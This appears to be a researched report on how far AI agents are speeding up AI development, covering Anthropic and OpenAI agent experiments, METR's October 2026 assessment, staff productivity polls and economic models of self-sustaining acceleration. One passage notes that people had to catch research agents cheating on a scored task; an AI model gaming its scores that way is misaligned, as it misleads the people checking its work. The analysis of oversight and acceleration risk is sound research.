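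The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that a better way of drawing out the large model's preferences would have helped. Anthropic's announcement calls the idea they tested the agents' most effective method, but the technical account by Wen and colleagues describes it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so it is unclear whether the researchers tried the best method at that scale. The project shows that agents can do original work on small models, but it is still unknown whether the results carry over to the models that companies sell.

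People also shaped the search. They picked the problem because it suited automation, wrote the scoring rules, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

### Choosing the next step

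Most research has no score to improve, and a researcher must repeatedly decide what to try next. To test how well Claude models make such decisions, Anthropic used records of its own staff's Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a direction that led the work off track before it recovered. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

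In an Anthropic test on moments when a human had chosen badly, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time.

The 20% result shows that the judge did not simply favour suggestions from other copies of Claude. But if both the 20% and 64% rates applied to Mythos Preview, the model would do better than people overall only if more than about two-thirds of all decisions were of the kind that people get wrong. Nobody knows the real proportion, and a researcher in the middle of a project cannot tell which kind of decision they are facing. The rise from 51% to 64% on the same set of moments is therefore the more useful finding. It indicates that newer models give better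 advice when a project has gone wrong, but does not yet show that they could direct one alone.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI made a broader claim on 6 September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that carries out clearly specified research work for the people directing it, even when a job would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The definition doesn't require a particular success rate or limit how much help a person may give. OpenAI also set the goal itself and measured whether it had met it.

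OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how heavily its researchers use agents. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. This ratio compares only hours, and an agent may accomplish less in an hour than a person does. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* therefore interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace.

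People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier labeled tasks as successful, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of running experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the output. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, so the record is not due to agents alone.

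Some of this work has gone directly into new models. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues observe that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the models and their safety tests, does not mention this contribution, so outsiders who relied on the card would not have known about it.

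Anthropic published its own estimate in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, saying that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could complete a whole research project that had no fixed score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was how to control a language model's personas, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

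They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and prose so dense that a reader could hardly tell what the agent had found. One agent tested a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix a fault in the agent software, and they also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but they did none of the technical work. This surprised the project's collaborators. Of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

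The agents failed because of poor judgement. Both began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had first considered, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never tried a new one, although 110 hours remained. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the papers were not good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

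Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool to check whether the agent software had caused the earlier result. The model made better use of real data but again produced no new contribution. This time it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas before it had tested any of them properly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Several of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, a bias they disclose. But the papers missed the standard by a wide margin, and the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, so biased grading is unlikely to explain the whole result.

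This is consistent with the weak-to-strong project, where the agents could tell from the score within hours whether an idea was working. In the two case studies, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and their decisions were poor.

How much this weakness slows AI development depends on what kind of work drives progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. It says that in between, developers mostly enlarge a system, fix what breaks and try again, and that Claude is already good at this. If this is right, agents could do much of the work without writing a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept this possibility and say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

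### What people still do

At OpenAI, people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Google's Pichai describes agents and researchers building models together, and says the company is "pretty far" from full recursive self-improvement. In the weak-to-strong project, people also had to catch the agents cheating, a job that grows with the number of agents.

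Checking work and choosing what to pursue have become bigger constraints as AI has made work easier to produce. Anthropic says its staff, working with Claude, now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic's report on how jobs there have changed identifies human attention and judgement as the limit on productivity, because Claude produces large amounts of text that somebody has to read and organise. The time each employee spends in meetings has risen by 20% over the past year.

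## How much faster AI makes AI development

Developing a model takes experiments, decisions and months of training as well as code, and AI speeds up some of these far more than others. An engineer who merges eight times as much code therefore does not make the next model arrive eight times sooner. Claims about AI's contribution often confuse four quantities: the share of code that AI wrote, the share of all development work that is automated, one person's gain in productivity, and the acceleration of the whole programme.

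Of the four, acceleration matters most for safety testing and is the hardest to measure, because there is no identical company working without AI to compare against.

### How high automation can bring little acceleration

Suppose a research project takes 20 working days. A researcher spends six days on code, two on analysing results, and two on designing the experiments and reviewing the work. The experiments run on the company's chips for the other ten days. Then AI agents take over 95% of the code and most of the analysis. The researcher now spends half a day on each, but still spends two days on design and review.

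AI has removed seven of the researcher's ten days of work on a project, so the automation share is about 70%, and the researcher finishes that work 3.3 times as fast. But the experiments still take ten days, so the project takes 13 days instead of 20. That is only about 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. Starting a second project while the experiments run would help only if the company had spare chips for it.

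The programme as a whole gains less again, because some progress comes from training models with more computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If algorithms improve 1.54 times as fast and training runs grow at their old rate, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

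2/3 × 1.54 + 1/3 ≈ 1.36.

AI can also create work for people, like the code review that became a bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewing the extra code took the researcher in the example two more days, the project would take 15 days and the overall speedup factor would fall to about 1.2, even if the company could truthfully say that AI writes 95% of its code.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures the automation share. The company samples tasks from internal records of its research and development, and Claude itself rates each task on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 to AL5, and AI does more of the work at higher levels. At AL4, AI leads the work under human supervision.

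AL4 work rose from less than 1% of the total in February 2026 to 26% in August. No work reached AL5. Slightly generous ratings in both months would not explain a rise that large, but the exact figure depends on how Claude distinguishes leading a task from helping with it. Claude is also rating work done by Claude, and outsiders cannot check the records.

The index does not measure time saved. If the tasks that Claude leads had made up 26% of everyone's working time and now took no human time, people would finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The real gain could be smaller, because people still supervise AL4 work and because the easiest tasks to hand over may also have been the shortest. It could also be larger, because AI saves time on tasks that people lead.

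Benjamin Todd extended the index's trend and forecast that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That forecast extrapolates a long way from a few months of data. The tasks that people still lead are probably also harder to automate, including those that need the open-ended judgement that agents lacked in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues.

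### What surveys and experiments find about productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked its research staff in an informal Slack poll how much more they got done with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. Among the 130 people who chose to answer, the median estimate was about four times as much. The poll offered a fixed set of answers and gave 1.25x as an example, which may have influenced the responses. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it took the result seriously and that the figure matched its own experience. It later cautioned that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to be reliable, partly because many employees have moved to different kinds of work since models became more capable.

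Redwood Research objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the 4x means. It might mean that AI helps as much as if every employee could think, type, read and hold meetings four times as fast, which Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration. It might mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which would be a much smaller gain because four people rarely finish in one week what one person could finish in four weeks. Or it might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This last figure can be high even if no project finishes sooner, because it also counts work that nobody would have done without AI, like the 800 fixes Claude shipped in April.

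Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration with Mythos Preview was about 1.55x. It believed well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. It recommended asking a smaller group who understand the different definitions and have thought about them, rather than collecting quick answers from everyone.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more value they produced.

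Experiments have found much smaller effects than the surveys. METR had software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) reported in a February update that with the tools of late 2025, developers from the original group needed 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, while newly recruited developers needed 4% less time. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the experiment missed some developers and tasks, possibly including those AI helps most. The participants were also open-source developers using public tools, not Anthropic staff using a stronger internal model.

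Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. He calculated that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a big one, since Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain.

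By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double the estimate staff had given a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

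### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a reliable figure for productivity would leave open how much it speeds up progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood Research models the pace of algorithmic progress as

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. With L at 4 and C unchanged, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Since algorithms account for two-thirds of progress in this model, overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. Applying the same formula to the other estimates gives the following results.

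| Estimate of the gain in labour | Size of gain | Implied pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55x | about 1.2x |
| Kwa's lower bound | 2x | about 1.3x |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4x | about 1.75x |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12x | about 2.9x |

The figures in the last two rows probably overstate the effect, because they treat the staff's answers as estimates of serial labour acceleration, which the polls did not ask about.

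The main dispute is over how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's formula gives about 5x, and Redwood believes the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8x. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview that the necessary gain was roughly ten times what it had observed, or about 40x.

Much of the disagreement is about the exponent on labour. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, less than a fourfold gain in labour would double overall progress, while at 0.3 it would take about 21x. Anthropic's 40x would require an exponent of about 0.25, which would mean that extra labour adds very little without more computing power. Alternatively, Anthropic may have meant that progress would double once its poll reached 40x, whatever the poll measures. Redwood Research asked the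 company to publish its model or let outsiders review it, because a developer that believes it needs a 40-fold gain will think it has much more time than one that believes it needs a fivefold gain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct way to estimate acceleration is to measure how fast models improve and then investigate why. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees and took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, training methods, computing power, headcount, code volumes and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic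 researchers met METR frequently and helped collect and analyse the data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project share the central estimate, but some disagreed.

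Even the low end could matter for safety tests. In the earlier example, a model is five months from a threshold and is tested every four months. With a speed-up of 1.3, it would cross the threshold after 3.8 months, just before the next test.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can track progress even after models have mastered some of them. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it had data from newer models.

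The result depends on how the scores are analysed. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic had the same problem in its system card for Mythos Preview. When it placed the change in trend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Placing the change one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave a factor of about 4.3, mostly because very few models came after it. The next release, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend line. METR's estimate is more robust than those early ones because it had several more months of data.

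METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's summary of METR's reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it in late 2025, but they do not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. People told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting them, and that fully autonomous contributions still play a smaller role.

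METR's factor of two compares Anthropic's current rate of progress with its earlier rate, not with the rate it would have now without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate, and AI would be making development about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The real figure may be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping to some extent during the earlier period.

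Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much of an increase in research labour a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report. Because algorithms drive only part of progress, she reasons, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or roughly 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour. She estimates the increase at about 10x today, with wide uncertainty.

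Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's 12x. The match would be more convincing if the poll were better evidence. Conversely, anyone who finds a tenfold gain in labour implausible has a reason to doubt either that progress has doubled or that AI caused most of the change.

METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. AECI mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making its recent growth look more impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and AECI has at times understated the practical gains from new models. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several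 times during the project, and it is not confident in this finding.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

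Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This makes it unlikely that METR badly misread the company's data, but it does not help outsiders choose between 1.3 and 3.

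### Where the measures clash

These sources agree that AI does far more of the work than it did a year ago and that the whole programme speeds up much less than individual tasks. Even the top of METR's range is a quarter of what staff report for their own productivity. They disagree about whether progress at Anthropic has doubled and whether the rest of the industry shows any acceleration.

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that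 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

In September, Anthropic again reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is closer to METR's conclusion than it sounds, since METR's confidence interval for AECI, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values below two. METR could also use models that finished training as late as October, and a sustained acceleration is a stricter test than a best guess about the current pace.

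Such a small difference is disputed because Anthropic made a doubling of progress due to AI one of the thresholds in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra believes that Anthropic has since crossed it. In its prospectus from early November, Anthropic says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

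The public trend across all developers looks different. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A new way of training can therefore nearly double the pace of progress, well before AI writes most of a company's code. No similar jump has followed, and in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

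This is partly because the public index leaves out unreleased models. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. That argument is much harder to make when Anthropic's internal models are included.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 on Epoch AI's index, four points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the two indexes had similar scales, growth at 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate would have added about 14 extra points in a year, so closing the four-point gap would explain less than a third of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than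 its competitors' models.

AI could be speeding up AI development even if the overall trend is steady. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how large the speedup is, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. The weakness of this argument is that the companies decide what evidence to release.

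Ramez Naam is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he interprets the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's heavy use of agents may be due less to the agents being better researchers than to their help being cheaper and more plentiful. But such tasks test what a model can do by itself, and METR found that Anthropic's gains came mostly from people working with AI. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its findings don't show whether OpenAI has sped up in the same way.

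## One-off gains and gains that compound

When a company starts to develop AI twice as fast, the speedup can fade within a year or two, or it can lead to further speedups. The third premise of the argument, that gains produce further gains, requires the second outcome. Economists make the same distinction between level effects and growth effects. A level effect is a one-time gain that moves development ahead by a fixed amount without changing its rate. A growth effect is a gain that makes the next one easier to find, so the rate rises.

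### What a 1% saving is worth

Taken alone, AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a level effect. Its size is easiest to judge against the growth that happens anyway. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A 1% cut in training time lets the same chips do about 1.01 times as much training. At fivefold growth, compute rises by that much in

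365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 5 ≈ 2.3 days

where ln is the natural logarithm. The saving is therefore worth about two days. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, it is worth about a day and a half of total progress. The developer keeps this lead and reaches every later level of training two days sooner, but the lead never grows to three.

A developer that finds a new 1% improvement in each model generation, with a generation every six months, gains less than five days a year. That makes progress about 1% faster, which is far too small to show up in any capability index.

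Now suppose that each generation finds twice the saving of the one before: 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. The first three savings, over 18 months, equal about 16 days of compute growth. All six, over three years, equal more than five months, and over half of that comes from the last one. So such a loop looks trivial early on. The doubling also has to stop soon, because the eighth saving would exceed 100%.

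### The research-production model

The standard model of how research turns into progress goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency: if A doubles, a developer needs half the training compute to reach a given level of ability. Let R be research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems doing research, and compute for experiments. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of A is

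R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up growth in A. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, meaning how quickly the percentage gain from the same effort shrinks as A grows. The ratio λ/β is r, the return to research effort. If effort doubles permanently, A eventually reaches 2^r times the level it would otherwise have had.

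In this model, a large speed-up can still be a level effect. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and effort and efficiency each triple every year. Then AI suddenly doubles the research effort, which goes on tripling yearly. Efficiency at first grows twice as fast. But the developer also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, and after a year efficiency is growing only 1.2 times as fast as it used to. After two years the factor is about 1.06. To keep the pace doubled, effort would have to keep growing at twice its old rate. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with either kind of effect, and the duration of the faster pace is better evidence of feedback than its peak.

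There is feedback when R depends on A. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

Today people and experiments still make up much of the effort, so a gain in efficiency raises R by less than its own size. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a condition with three factors:

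r × (effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. When the product of these factors exceeds 1, progress speeds up even if the developer hires nobody and buys no chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that goes to infinity in finite time.

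The equations that predict infinite capability by a finite date treat feedback as instantaneous. If each round of AI improving AI takes at least a few months, finite gains from each generation cannot add up to infinite capability by any date. Ord finds that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that some growth paths are faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity at a finite date. Even finite gains could still arrive faster than a testing schedule can handle.

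### The case for a software explosion

Much of the modern case comes from Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation. Davidson and Daniel Eth's 2025 Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considers systems that could handle the whole development cycle, from framing research questions to testing the finished model. The hypothesis is that such systems would quickly build better ones, and that better software alone could sustain the process on existing chips.

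Gains could still compound if the software loop is weak. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two slower loops, in which AI also improves chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that raise one another's productivity. In this model, automation can offset diminishing returns through these links and through higher output that funds further research, so one loop can make up for a shortfall in another.

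The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues brought this case to a wider audience. Its contributors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the companies now employ.

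The estimates of r, the return to effort, come from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. No company has reached full automation, and the projection uses historical returns to human effort to predict the returns to AI effort.

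Naam disputes that last step in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but it helps much less with harder problems, and the benefit sometimes levels off. In the model's terms, λ would be small for copies of the same AI, and a million copies would be equivalent to far fewer than a million researchers. He admits that there is little experimental data. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, is also widely credited to a large group of agents, which suggests that copies can sometimes achieve more together than the experiments imply.

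### Compute as a bottleneck

A long-standing objection to a software explosion is that research needs chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A developer with enough chips to test 100 ideas a month gains little from an AI that proposes 1,000, unless the AI can also tell which 100 are worth testing.

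How much this constraint matters depends on how large the tests must be. Suppose an idea can be trusted only after a test at a tenth of the scale of the largest training run. If that run grows fivefold a year and the developer's chip capacity grows 3.3-fold, as world capacity does, the developer can run only about two-thirds as many tests each year as the year before. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and AI might improve those predictions. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

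Better algorithms may also need large training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and others found that efficiency in pre-training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms, A. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 adds nothing unless T also rises. They also offer a less restrictive explanation for the gap between the two scales, which is that researchers may have looked mainly for large-scale methods because they expected compute to keep growing.

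Some of the work AI does best, such as speeding up kernels, has its own limit. A series of these gains can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which ends when the remaining cost comes from parts of training that AI has not improved. This is Amdahl's law applied to progress over several generations.

Revenue can loosen the compute limit, since a company with better models can sell more and buy more chips. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's recent gains to spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capability. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not rule out spending on experiments and on running agents. Those agents are part of the AI help that METR credits with most of the acceleration, so the sceptics and METR may partly be describing the same cause.

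### How strong the loop is now

The model's results are only as reliable as its inputs, and the most important inputs are the least well known. Cunningham and colleagues collected the estimates below.

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4–5x a year | Measured, with little data since 2024 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year in pre-training; 3.5x or 10x for all methods | Inferred from progress that compute does not explain |
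| Growth in staff at frontier companies | 2–3x a year | Headcount, which includes people who do no research |
| Capability gained from efficiency | About 4.5 index points per doubling | Inferred from the effect of training compute |
| Effort gained from capability | Unknown | Almost no direct evidence |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | Unknown | No published data |

Because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They then calculate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to add about 15% to research effort for acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

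The paper's estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026, which works out to about 9% a point over those 16 points, well short of 15%. The paper treats the fourfold figure as very likely too high, and the staff were describing a different model, Mythos Preview. According to the paper, the gain per point is also probably rising, so the average may understate what the newest models add. In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's economists, describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

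The table recalculates the strength of the loop, which is the product of the three factors, for two estimates of the gain in labour and three values of r. It shows how much the result depends on these two inputs. Acceleration sustains itself when the loop's strength is above 1.

| Gain in labour over 16 points | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Redwood Research's guess) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
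| 4x (Anthropic staff, March 2026) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.07 |

Only the most generous pair of assumptions passes. All six results are probably too high, because they count a gain in labour as a gain in total effort, which also includes compute.

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. With Redwood Research's guess and r at 1, it would have to be about 5.6 times as strong, close to the bottom of his range. With the staff's figure, it would need less than twice its present strength. That figure comes from a quick poll in a chat application, so how far away the threshold looks depends largely on how much weight one gives the poll.

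Naam also cites the performance of OpenAI's models on the company's own research tasks. The models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate at a task length of about three hours. The tasks and models differ, so the ratio between these two lengths means little, but the OpenAI figures are consistent with the frequent human help that the company reports on longer tasks.

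Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view by looking at spending. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models improved very suddenly, where persistence turns up many overlooked results. His argument is about how fast the unknown factor in the table could change, which is hard to infer from past averages.

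In an October poll, Anthropic staff doubled the productivity estimate they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which offers a rough check on whether that factor has already changed. At 15% a point, a doubling exceeds the threshold only if the newer model is less than about five points ahead. At Anthropic's recent pace of some 29 points a year on its own index, five points takes about two months. The polls were further apart than that, so even these optimistic answers suggest the loop is still below the threshold. Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

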